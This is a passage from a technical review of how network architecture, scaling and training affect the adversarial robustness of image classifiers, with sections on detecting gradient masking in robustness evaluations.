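Hierarchical convolution, a related design that has been tested only on small images, also splits the channels into groups but feeds each group's output into the next. On CIFAR-10, it raised the PGD-20 accuracy of Huang, Lu and colleagues' large network from 57.5% to 59.5%, a larger gain than from any of their other changes to the block.

The inverted bottleneck, which widens the channels in the middle of a block where a ResNet block narrows them, did not help either. In the conversion, it lowered ℓ∞ accuracy by 2.2 points and ℓ2 accuracy by 10.4. It also lowered accuracy by 2.9 points in the short ordinary training, so the attack may not be the only reason for the drops.

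Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern on ResNet-50, where making the middle of every block four times as wide as its ends lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 30.4% to 25.3%. But they used ordinary 3×3 convolutions, which need many weights when the middle is wide. To keep the total number of weights constant, they had to shrink the ends of the first-stage blocks from 256 channels to 16. ConvNeXt doesn't have to do this because its depthwise convolutions need fewer weights, so the result is weak evidence against its block.

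### Larger filters, dilation and dense connections

ConvNeXt uses 7×7 filters inside its blocks. Enlarging the 3×3 filters of ResNet-50 seems to help at first, but it also adds many parameters. The table compares larger filters with extra depth, using *RobArch* results from the same single-step training.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | PGD-10 at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, 3×3 filters | 26 million | 56.1% | 30.4% |
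| ResNet-50, 5×5 filters | 46 million | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| ResNet-101, 3×3 filters | 45 million | 58.0% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-50, 7×7 filters | 76 million | 59.7% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-152, 3×3 filters | 60 million | 61.6% | 35.9% |

Adding depth improves robustness more than enlarging the filters does, and it adds fewer parameters. This was also true of the redesigned networks, where going from 3×3 to 7×7 filters more than doubled the parameter count of a 46-million-parameter network and lowered its robust accuracy from 42.1% to 40.7%.

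This objection doesn't apply to depthwise convolutions. In a ConvNeXt block with 384 channels, the 7×7 depthwise filters account for less than 2% of the weights. No named step in the conversion enlarges the filters, so the 2.1-point rise just before Layer Scale probably includes the effect of larger filters, but other changes may have contributed.

The benefit of larger filters may also depend on image size. On 32-pixel images, Huang, Lu and colleagues found no general benefit from filters of up to 9×9. When they enlarged the images to 128 pixels, larger filters helped, but robust accuracy was always lower than on the original images.

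Dilation spaces out the nine points of a 3×3 filter so that it covers a larger area without adding weights. The filter spans 5×5 positions with a dilation of 2 and 7×7 with a dilation of 3. In ResNet-50, these settings lowered PGD-10 accuracy to 28.4% and 28.0%, respectively. Peng and colleagues suggest that a larger field of view helps the attacker, and that full 7×7 filters avoid the drop in accuracy only because they add capacity.

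A simpler explanation is that dilated filters, which skip neighbouring pixels, classify less well in general. Clean accuracy also fell, by 3 to 4 points, and the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack was about 54% with or without dilation. That share rose to 58% with full 7×7 filters, which cover the same area as a dilation of 3.

Dense connections, which feed the outputs of several earlier blocks into each new one, brought no clear gain in ResNet-50. Using two earlier outputs raised robust accuracy by 0.3 points, which could be chance, and using three lowered it by a point. Yet DenseNet-161, which is designed around dense connections, reached 35.4% with 29 million parameters, nearly matching ResNet-152, which has twice as many. Dense connections may therefore work well when the network is designed for them.

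## Combining the choices and scaling up

Most of the evidence so far comes from changing one part of a network at a time. A designer will usually want several changes at once, often in a network much larger than ResNet-50. Combining changes improves robustness by less than the sum of their separate gains, and most of these gains shrink as networks grow.

### Four changes to ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues applied their changes to ResNet-50 one after another, keeping the network at about 26 million parameters. They changed the depth and width first, then the stem (postponed downsampling and 96 channels), then added squeeze-and-excitation, and then replaced ReLU with SiLU. They used the same single-step training for every version. The table compares each change's gain in this sequence with its gain when made alone in the original ResNet-50. Gains are in percentage points under PGD-10 at 4/255.

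| Change | Robust accuracy after the change | Gain in sequence | Gain alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ResNet-50 | 30.6% | – | – |
| New depth and width | 33.9% | 3.28 | 3.28 |
| New stem | 34.9% | 1.03 | 3.96 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 36.4% | 1.53 | 2.05 |
| SiLU | 39.7% | 3.22 | 3.48 |
| Total | – | 9.06 | 12.77 |

The separate gains from the four changes add up to 12.8 points, but combining the changes gave 9.1. At a budget of 8/255, the figures are 9.1 and 6.4. In both cases, the sum overestimates the combined gain by about 40%.

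The stem accounts for 2.9 of the 3.7 points of overlap. Its figure in the last column is the sum of the results from separate tests of postponed downsampling and the wider stem. These two changes may overlap with each other, with the new depth and width, or with both. An overlap with depth could arise because postponed downsampling and extra early blocks both add processing while the resolution is still high. The overlaps for squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU are small enough to be due to chance.

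The measured gain from each change also depends on the order in which the changes were added. Depth and width came first, so their full gain was counted. If the stem had come first, its gain would probably have been larger and those of depth and width smaller. The order doesn't affect the final accuracy, but it makes the sequential gains a poor guide to which change to drop.

Clean accuracy rose from 56.1% to 62.0%. The new stem contributed only 0.15 points of this, while squeeze-and-excitation contributed 2.2 and the other two changes 1.8 each.

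The redesign keeps the number of parameters constant but increases computation, because moving blocks to earlier stages makes a network slower. This extra computation is unlikely to explain the whole gain. With the same single-step training, ResNet-152 reached only 35.9%, even though it has more than twice as many parameters as the redesigned ResNet-50 and probably needs more computation.

### AutoAttack results at three sizes

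Peng and colleagues then trained three networks, and a redesigned version of each, from random weights with a multi-step attack. WRN-101-2 is a ResNet-101 whose 3×3 convolutions are twice as wide. Each cell gives the original network's result first and the redesigned network's second.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 26 → 26 million | 63.9% → 70.2% | 35.0% → 44.1% |
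| ResNet-101 | 45 → 46 million | 67.1% → 71.9% | 39.8% → 46.3% |
| WRN-101-2 | 127 → 104 million | 69.3% → 73.4% | 42.0% → 48.9% |

The redesigned ResNet-50 beats the original WRN-101-2, which has almost five times as many parameters. The redesign adds 9.2 points for ResNet-50 and less for the two larger networks, 6.5 for ResNet-101 and 6.9 for WRN-101-2.

Part of the gain comes from classifying more unmodified images correctly. In the original ResNet-50, 54.7% of correct answers remain correct under AutoAttack. If that share had stayed the same, the higher clean accuracy would have added about 3.4 points of robust accuracy. The other 5.7 points come from the share rising to 62.9%.

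The redesigned networks also score 1.0 to 2.4 points higher than XCiT transformers of similar size, but they don't clearly beat ConvNeXt. Reznik and colleagues list AutoAttack results for many public models on the same 1,000 images. In that list, the redesigned WRN-101-2 scores 49.6%, while a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, trained by Singh and colleagues, scores 50.1% with about a quarter of the parameters.

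The training recipe may explain why ConvNeXt-T scored higher than the redesigned ResNet-50, because ConvNeXt-T started from an ordinarily trained network and used heavy augmentation. With the single-step recipe of Peng and colleagues, which has neither, ConvNeXt-T reached only 10.5% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 39.7% for the redesigned ResNet-50. Training the redesigned ResNet-50 with the ConvNeXt recipe would show whether its lower score in the first comparison comes from its architecture.

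### Do the gains survive scale?

Xie and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how a single design choice, the activation function, performs across model sizes. They trained ResNets of several sizes with ReLU and with SiLU and tested them with PGD-200 at 4/255. The largest, a ResNeXt-152, is three times as deep as ResNet-50, has 3×3 convolutions four times as wide, and uses 380-pixel images.

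| Network | Image side | ReLU | SiLU | Gain (pp) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 224 | 33.0% | 42.3% | 9.3 |
| ResNeXt-50, four times as wide | 224 | 36.7% | 45.1% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 380 | 36.9% | 44.1% | 7.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 224 | 39.4% | 46.0% | 6.6 |
| ResNeXt-152, four times as wide | 380 | 46.3% | 51.2% | 4.9 |

The better the ReLU network already is, the less switching to SiLU helps, even relative to the number of errors left to correct. SiLU removes 14% of the errors that the smallest network makes under attack, but only 9% of those that the largest makes. This fits the suggestion by Pang and colleagues that smooth activation functions help most when a network is too small for its task.

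A 4.9-point gain is still large for a change that adds no parameters. ResNet-152 with SiLU and 224-pixel images is about as robust as the much wider ResNeXt-152 with ReLU and 380-pixel images.

On CIFAR-10, the redesign's gains also shrink as the networks get larger. Peng and colleagues applied their principles to three wide ResNets and trained them with the original 50,000 images alone or with extra images from a generative model. The table gives the gain under AutoAttack at 8/255, in percentage points.

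| Network | Parameters | No extra images | 1 million extra | 50 million extra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WRN-28-10 | 37 million | 3.5 | 3.5 | – |
| WRN-34-12 | 67 million | 2.4 | 2.9 | – |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

For the largest network, the gain also shrinks as training data grows, and the last figure could be due to chance. The gain also depends on the training loss, as WRN-28-10 gained only 0.3 points when trained with TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training. Peng and colleagues summarise their CIFAR gains as a consistent 1 to 3 points, which leaves out this variation.

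The stem's benefit on ImageNet was also much smaller in larger transformers. Together, these results suggest that architecture matters most when the network and the dataset are small. It can still matter in larger networks, since Peng and colleagues gained 6.9 points at about 100 million parameters.

### Compound scaling and EfficientNet-L1

Compound scaling means increasing depth, width and image resolution together. In the SiLU networks of Xie and colleagues, the gains from increasing each one separately add up to 8.3 points, while increasing all three in ResNeXt-152 gained 8.9. With ReLU, the separate gains add up to 14.0 points and the combined gain was 13.3. So the gains from the three increases hardly overlap, unlike those from the design changes to ResNet-50.

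Xie and colleagues next tested EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks designed partly by automatic search for ordinary training. Its blocks already contain squeeze-and-excitation and SiLU, and its larger versions increase depth, width and resolution in fixed proportions. From the smallest version, B0, to B7, robust accuracy under PGD-200 rose from 37.6% to 57.0% and clean accuracy from 65.1% to 79.8%. The still larger EfficientNet-L1 added only 1.0 point of robust accuracy and 0.7 points of clean accuracy.

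A better training recipe then brought EfficientNet-L1 to 58.6% robust and 82.2% clean accuracy. It used 200 epochs of training, lower weight decay, stronger augmentation, two kinds of regularisation that randomly switch off parts of the network, early stopping and weight averaging. Together, these changes added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, much less than recipe changes added for small ConvNeXt and ViT networks.

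The 58.6% figure can't be compared directly with AutoAttack results. The 21 robust networks in Reznik and colleagues' tables are 1.1 to 6.0 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, and EfficientNet-L1 would probably also lose a few points.

The EfficientNet results also support scaling more than they support the EfficientNet design. Under Peng and colleagues' single-step recipe, EfficientNet-B5 reached 33.3% with 30 million parameters, well behind the redesigned ResNet-50.

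### A transformer with a billion parameters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ViT-g/14, a plain vision transformer with 14-pixel patches and no convolutional stem. It has about a billion parameters, about five times as many as Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The smaller ViT-H/14 had the same clean accuracy and reached 69.8% under AutoAttack.

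Most of the training images came from DataComp-1B, a collection of about 1.3 billion web images with captions instead of class labels. A frozen text encoder turns each caption into a vector. The image network learns to map each image to a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from other captions' vectors, while the attack perturbs the image to make this harder.

Training at this scale would be unaffordable with full-size images and strong attacks throughout, so Wang and colleagues divided it into stages.

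1. The network trains on 5.12 billion samples shrunk to 84 pixels, with two attack steps. Each image gives 36 tokens instead of the 256 it would give at 224 pixels.
2. It then trains on 38.4 million samples at 224 pixels, with three attack steps.
3. A last stage uses 6.4 million samples at 336 pixels.

ViT-g/14 still needed about 12 times as much training computation as Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that training ViT-g/14 at full resolution and with strong attacks from the start would have taken 20 times more computation than it did.

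The staged approach was tested on ViT-B/16, using only ImageNet. Pre-training at 112 pixels instead of 224 cut computation to a quarter and lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one attack step instead of three in pre-training made no difference. Without the later stage at full resolution, accuracy was only 39.3%.

The next table shows how model size and data interact. All the networks used the staged training, and those with extra images also trained for longer.

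| Network | Images added to ImageNet | Clean | PGD-20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | none | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | none | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 83.3% | 68.2% |

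Scaling from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points when training on ImageNet alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. With the same number of training samples, adding ImageNet-21K raised ViT-L from 54.7% to 56.1%, so more varied data helps even without longer training.

Wang and colleagues compared architectures only at smaller sizes. On ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B by 1.7 points under PGD-20. With LAION-400M added, ViT-L beat ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points, and they chose ViT for the largest runs. But ViT-L has about 300 million parameters, compared with 198 million for ConvNeXt-L, and needs nearly twice the computation per image, so its lead may come from its size as much as from its design.

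Swin could not be trained this way without modification. A 112-pixel image leaves a 3×3 grid in Swin's last stage, which is smaller than the 7×7 windows in which it computes attention.

The experiments with ViT-H and ViT-g varied neither the stem nor the activation function. The 71.0% result therefore shows that a plain transformer with patches can be very robust given enough data. Whether a convolutional stem would improve that result is unknown.

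ViT-g/14 also scored 70.4% against ℓ2 perturbations and 46.7% against ℓ1, although it was trained only against ℓ∞. Image size may explain part of this. If the tests used 336-pixel images, as the last training stage did, a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allowed less change per pixel than at 224. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, testing Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels instead of 224 raised its ℓ2 accuracy from 47.0% to 56.2%, but its ℓ∞ accuracy only from 57.7% to 59.4%.

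Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, nearly matching ViT-g/14. They credit synthetic training images, larger models, and measures to counter oscillation in the loss, which led to overfitting. Synthetic images may complicate such comparisons. Pan, Tang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RobustBench*, investigate whether these images inflate robustness scores when they closely resemble the test images.

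### The leading architectures on RobustBench

The RobustBench ranking for ImageNet at 4/255 lags behind these results. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the ranking's 30 adversarially trained models in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024. The top entry was a Swin-L with 62.1% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network to suppress small variations of its features around their mean. Without MeanSparse, the Swin-L of Liu and colleagues has 59.6% robust accuracy, so part of the lead comes from a step after training.

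The next table leaves out models with such additions and shows a selection of leading and older designs. Reznik and colleagues list all these AutoAttack results for the same 1,000 images.

| Network | Parameters | Stem | Activation | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 4×4 patches | GELU | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (Singh and colleagues) | 198 million | convolutional | GELU | 60.5% |
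| ConvNeXt-L (Liu and colleagues) | 198 million | 4×4 patches | GELU | 60.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B (Singh and colleagues) | 89 million | convolutional | GELU | 58.5% |
| ViT-B (Singh and colleagues) | 87 million | convolutional | GELU | 56.0% |
| Redesigned WRN-101-2 (Peng and colleagues) | 104 million | convolutional | SiLU | 49.6% |
| ResNet-101 (Liu and colleagues) | 45 million | convolutional, max-pooling | ReLU | 42.2% |

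Another Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR, scores 61.4%. With 1,000 images, sampling error could easily reorder the top few networks.

The top networks all use smooth activations and a staged layout, but their stems differ. The two ConvNeXt-L networks are only 0.4 points apart, which is consistent with the small effect of ConvNeXt's stem on ℓ∞ robustness in controlled tests. The top networks are also newer, larger and more heavily trained than the ResNets, so the ranking can't show how much any of these design choices contributes.

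### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

A robust model's clean accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary training would achieve. Bunzel therefore compared each RobustBench model with the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of the same or closest standard architecture. On ImageNet, the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average (median 7.7), with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4.

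The adversarially trained models' accuracy averaged 17.9 points below that of the best ordinary ImageNet model of any design, which reached 91.0%. This gap is larger than in the matched comparison because it also reflects the best model's better architecture and additional training data. It is more useful for choosing between available models, while the matched comparison is a better measure of how adversarial training affects a given network.

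Even the matched figures are approximate, because the reference accuracies come from papers and model libraries with different training recipes. If a robust model was trained with a modern recipe and its reference with an old one, robust training may appear to reduce accuracy less than it does. That could explain why one robust model had higher accuracy than its ordinary counterpart.

The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Larger networks probably contributed, since Xie and colleagues found that they lose less clean accuracy to adversarial training. Their ResNet-50 with SiLU was 7.1 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 with ReLU, while their EfficientNet-L1 was only 1.9 points less accurate than an ordinary version with the same training set-up.

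Redesigning a network can recover clean accuracy too, as the 6.3-point rise for ResNet-50 shows. But the redesigned network might also do better with ordinary training, so comparing it with an ordinary ResNet-50 would understate how much clean accuracy it loses under adversarial training.

### Choosing with a small or a large budget

With a few GPUs and only ImageNet to train on, the following order is reasonable.

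1. Start from public weights of an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-T and use heavy augmentation. Even with its own patch stem, two attack steps and 50 epochs of adversarial training, this network is more robust than the redesigned ResNet-50.
2. Switch to the convolutional stem if attacks in other norms matter.
3. If the network has to be a ResNet, replace ReLU with SiLU first, because this is the simplest change and brings the largest gain on its own. Then move blocks from the last stage to earlier ones, add squeeze-and-excitation, and change the stem last.
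4. Try testing at 256 pixels before training a larger network.

With enough computation for networks of 200 million parameters or more, the amount of data should decide the architecture.

1. With ImageNet alone, choose Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L. Going beyond this size is hard to justify, given how little ViT-H gained over ViT-L.
2. With hundreds of millions of images, choose a plain ViT. Pre-train it on small images with one or two attack steps, then fine-tune at full resolution with three.
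3. Before the main run, train ViT-B or ViT-L with both kinds of stem on a sample of the same data. A short trial would show whether the convolutional stem's gain on ImageNet holds with more data.

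## Checking that a gain is not gradient masking

A new architecture can raise measured robust accuracy through gradient masking alone. Adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation budget, but an attack that follows the network's gradients no longer finds them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training. That is reassuring for the networks compared so far, but a new component can introduce masking even into an adversarially trained network.

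### How an architecture can mask gradients by accident

An attack follows gradients, so it gets no guidance where an activation function is flat. The logistic function, for example, has a slope of only 0.00005 at an input of 10. A very steep function causes the same problem because it is nearly flat on either side of the step. If s is the logistic function, s(1000x) has a slope of 250 at x = 0 but only about 10⁻¹⁹ at a distance of 0.05. A small perturbation could move the input across the step and change the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient on either side is too small to guide an attack there.

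Operations that round or select values can make the gradient wrong or undefined. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, mention an activation function that keeps only the k largest values. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, which makes the loss jump. They consider this masking deliberate, but a designer could add a similar operation for other reasons. Athalye and colleagues also list random operations, which make each gradient a noisy sample, and very deep computations, in which gradients vanish or explode.

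Ordinary networks can mask their gradients through rounding alone. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained several networks to tell filled from empty bubbles on voting ballots, without any defence. On the first step of PGD, a ResNet-20 gave a gradient of exactly zero for all 1,000 bubble images tested. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's final scores z is

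$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=p-y$$

where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. If the correct class leads by a score of g, the other class has a probability of about e⁻ᵍ. A 32-bit number cannot represent values much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so at a lead of about 104 this probability becomes zero, p equals y, and the attack has no direction to follow. Some accuracy remained even when Mahmood and colleagues put no limit on the perturbation. They fixed the attack by computing the loss from the scores instead of the probabilities.

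Rounding is an unlikely cause of gradient masking on ImageNet, because the training loss of Xie and colleagues' ReLU network, 2.71, corresponds to a probability of only about 7% for the correct label. Single-step training is a more realistic concern, because a network can learn gradients that mislead the weak attack it trains against.

### Five checks

Most of the following checks come from the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues describe. They are listed roughly in order of effort, and a fair comparison requires running them on both the original network and the new one.

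1. Run more attack steps. Accuracy should fall and then level off. If it is still falling at the end, the attack was too short. If one step does more damage than many, the longer attack has probably got stuck. Levelling off isn't sufficient evidence by itself, because a stuck attack also levels off.
2. Raise the perturbation budget. Accuracy should approach zero. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square, so no network can truly score above 0.1% on ImageNet's validation set. If accuracy stays well above that or stops falling, the attack is failing.
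3. Attack without the network's own gradients. A query-based attack sees only the outputs, and a transferred attack uses perturbations computed on another network. Both have less information than a gradient attack and should do less damage. Random sampling of 100,000 or more perturbations should not succeed where the gradient attack fails.
4. Substitute a smooth function for any suspicious operation in the backward pass alone, as Xie and colleagues did with ReLU. A large drop in accuracy means that the original gradients were misleading the attack. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation.
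5. Plot the loss around a few images, along one direction that leads to an adversarial example and another at right angles to it. The surface should be reasonably smooth. Spikes and flat areas are warnings.

### Smooth activation functions

Xie and colleagues measured their ImageNet gains with PGD, so they ran several of these checks on ResNet-50 with SiLU. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 48.7% after 5 attack steps, 43.7% after 10, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. The last 150 steps lowered it by only 0.4 percentage points, so more steps would probably change little. Doubling the budget to 8/255 lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 accuracy fell to zero. The loss surface around a randomly chosen photograph was also much smoother than with ReLU.

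Xie and colleagues did not report a query-based or transfer attack on this network. They used AutoAttack only for their CIFAR-10 networks and released the ImageNet models for others to test. The nine-point gain that Bai and colleagues got with GELU is stronger evidence on ImageNet because they measured it under AutoAttack.

SiLU's gain is also so large that masking is unlikely to explain all of it. To do so, PGD would have to overstate the SiLU network's accuracy by 9.3 points more than it overstates the ReLU network's. Among the robust networks that Reznik and colleagues list, the amount by which PGD-100 overstates accuracy relative to AutoAttack differs by at most 4.9 points between any two.

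Masking may have made SiLU's gain look smaller than it is. ReLU's zero slopes deprive an attack of gradient information, so PGD should overstate the ReLU network's accuracy more than the SiLU network's. This effect seems small, since replacing ReLU's slopes with Softplus's strengthened a single-step attack on an adversarially trained ReLU network by only 0.7 points.

### The redesigned ResNets under two attacks

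Peng and colleagues tested their redesigned networks with PGD-100 and AutoAttack at 4/255. The table shows, in percentage points, the gain from the redesign under each attack and how much PGD-100 overstates accuracy relative to AutoAttack before and after the redesign.

| Network | Gain, PGD-100 | Gain, AutoAttack | Overstatement by PGD-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 4.0 → 3.6 |
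| ResNet-101 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 3.3 → 2.1 |

In all three networks, the gain was larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, so PGD overstated robustness by less after the redesign. If the redesign had merely made PGD less effective, the gain should have been smaller under AutoAttack, which uses a stronger and more varied set of attacks. The differences of 0.4 points could be chance, but nothing in the table suggests masking.

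Accuracy also falls as the perturbation budget grows, as it should. Under PGD-100, the redesigned ResNet-50 scores 60.1% at 2/255, 47.8% at 4/255 and 21.8% at 8/255. Peng and colleagues did not report larger budgets in this comparison, so the results don't show whether accuracy would reach zero.

The comparison covers the complete redesign. Peng and colleagues measured the separate changes to the stem, the activation and the block with PGD-10, and ten steps may be too few for an exact figure. In the SiLU network of Xie and colleagues, accuracy was 1.4 points higher after 10 steps than after 200. If this error is the same with and without a change, it doesn't affect the measured gain, but gains of about a point from a single change are still less certain than the gain from the complete redesign.

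PGD usually seems to put networks in the right order. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ranked 14 robust ImageNet networks by accuracy under PGD-50 at 8/255 and under AutoAttack at 4/255. The two rankings agreed on 88 of the 91 pairs, despite the different budgets. PGD therefore seems adequate for choosing between networks that differ clearly, as long as neither contains an unusual operation.

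### A defence that AutoAttack overrated

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, makes copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to them and feeds them all to one network. Small classifiers attached to several layers each score every class. CrossMax then combines these scores. It subtracts the highest score within each layer, then subtracts the highest score for each class across layers, and keeps the third-highest score for each class. A tiny change to the image can change which layer supplies that score.

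The defence looked convincing because it did well under AutoAttack without adversarial training and had interpretable gradients. An attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced cat-like features, which researchers had previously seen in robust networks.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) plotted the loss surface and found it full of spikes. Turning off the defense's randomness made the surface much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. Averaging the loss over many random draws also smoothed it on a large scale.

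They then tested whether the original attack could find adversarial examples known to exist. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image had a differently classified neighbour within the perturbation budget. The attack found this neighbour only 60% of the time, so its failures on the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

The next table shows how accuracy fell as the attack was adapted to the defence. Results are averaged over ten runs, using 100 test images and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each row with a plus sign includes the changes above it.

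| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging gradients over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, another loss and other adjustments | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a simple average while computing the perturbation reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other single step. The attack transferred from this simpler version lowered accuracy by 21 points more than a direct attack on the full defence, so the defence clearly failed the third check.

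A faulty attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is, as happened in the first version of this evaluation. It ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output, so the total perturbation could reach ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and use a separate program to check them against the original photographs, which is a sensible precaution for any robustness test.

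### MeanSparse, a borderline case

MeanSparse, the operation added to the Swin-L at the top of the RobustBench ranking, deserves the same scrutiny. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, insert it before every activation function of a network that has finished adversarial training. They first compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel over the training set. The operation then replaces a value a by

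$$\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where one setting, α, applies to the whole network. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 2.6 points on ImageNet, 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100.

Part of this gain could be real. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.3 and the operation replaces every value within 0.1 of the mean with the mean. If a perturbation moves a value from 0.25 to 0.35, the output is 0.3 both times, so the operation has removed the perturbation's effect. But a perturbation that moves the value to 0.45 makes the output jump from 0.3 to 0.45. The gradient at 0.25 is zero, so the attack can't use it to detect that jump. Other channels still supply gradients, but the attack has less information than before.

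Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the zero gradient hinders training, so they add the operation after training. They choose α by searching for the value that gives the highest measured robustness while preserving clean accuracy. This search favors any value at which the attack fails, whether because the network is more robust or because adversarial examples are harder to find.

A similar defence shows that AutoAttack can show a gain of this size where none exists. Kulkarni and Weng let a network make a first prediction, then run it again using mainly the neurons that matter most for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, two versions of this method raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a wide ResNet from 56.2% to 58.6% and 59.0%. When Kulkarni and Weng added perturbations computed on the unmodified network, accuracy was 56.1% with or without the defence. A perturbation that makes the first prediction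 wrong also makes the defence keep the wrong neurons.

Kulkarni and Weng then added random noise before the first prediction. Gains of 1.3 and 1.8 points remained under the full set of attacks. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, their better version gained 2.9 points under AutoAttack but only 0.8 under the full set.

The same tests apply to MeanSparse. The first computes perturbations on the unmodified Swin-L and transfers them to the model with MeanSparse. The second treats the operation as the identity in the backward pass, which restores the missing gradients. If most of the 2.6-point gain remained under both tests, masking would be an unlikely explanation. An AutoAttack score alone can't settle whether the gain comes from masking, so comparisons between architectures should use the Swin-L without MeanSparse.

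### Diagnostics from the gradients themselves

Two papers from 2026 propose measurements that could help detect gradient masking earlier. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, studied networks that learn by guessing a label and receiving a reward if it is right. A small convolutional network trained this way on CIFAR-10 had 56% accuracy under PGD, compared with 5% after ordinary training. The attack's ℓ2 budget was 7, which is 14 times the usual 0.5 for these images, so such high accuracy is suspicious. Perturbations transferred from the ordinary network lowered the accuracy to 8%.

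To explain why PGD failed, they measured the cosine between the gradients at consecutive attack steps. It was about 0.8 for the ordinary network, where the attack kept moving in much the same direction. For the reward-trained network it was about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other. Its gradients were also about six times smaller during the attack.

This cosine is useful because the attack already computes the gradients it needs. But a low value can also occur without gradient masking, since an attack may step back and forth across a maximum of the loss once it has reached one, or because its step size is too large. A low value is therefore better treated as a reason to run transferred attacks than as proof of masking.

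Transferred attacks also cast doubt on the version that Zou and colleagues recommend, which combines rewards with adversarial training. Its accuracy was 48.6% under direct PGD but 22.6% under perturbations from a network with ordinary adversarial training. It was still more robust to these perturbations than the other networks tested, so the combination may help, but by much less than the PGD figure suggests.

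Wang, Luo and colleagues propose a robustness score that needs no attack. For each test photograph, they compute one gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. They then reduce the photograph and the gradient to edge maps and measure how well the two overlap. They expect the gradient of a robust network to follow the visible structure of the image, and that of a less robust network to be more scattered.

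Computing the score from ten photographs takes about 18 seconds for all 14 ImageNet networks on one data-centre GPU. AutoAttack took 5.4 hours for a single large network on 1,000 photographs. Across several groups of models, including some that process both images and text, the score agreed with attack-based rankings on about 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The score is less suitable for judging small architectural gains because it ranks networks without estimating how much their accuracy differs. It was also less reliable among ViT and XCiT models, whose gradients look more fragmented and patchy. The choice of stem could directly change that pattern, so a convolutional stem might improve the score without improving robustness.

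There is also no good evidence that the score detects masking. Wang and colleagues judged it by its agreement with PGD and AutoAttack, whose results masking can distort. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense had gradients with clear visual structure, but an adapted attack defeated it. Wang and colleagues present the score as a first screening before proper attacks, which seems the right use for it.

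### What AutoAttack cannot settle

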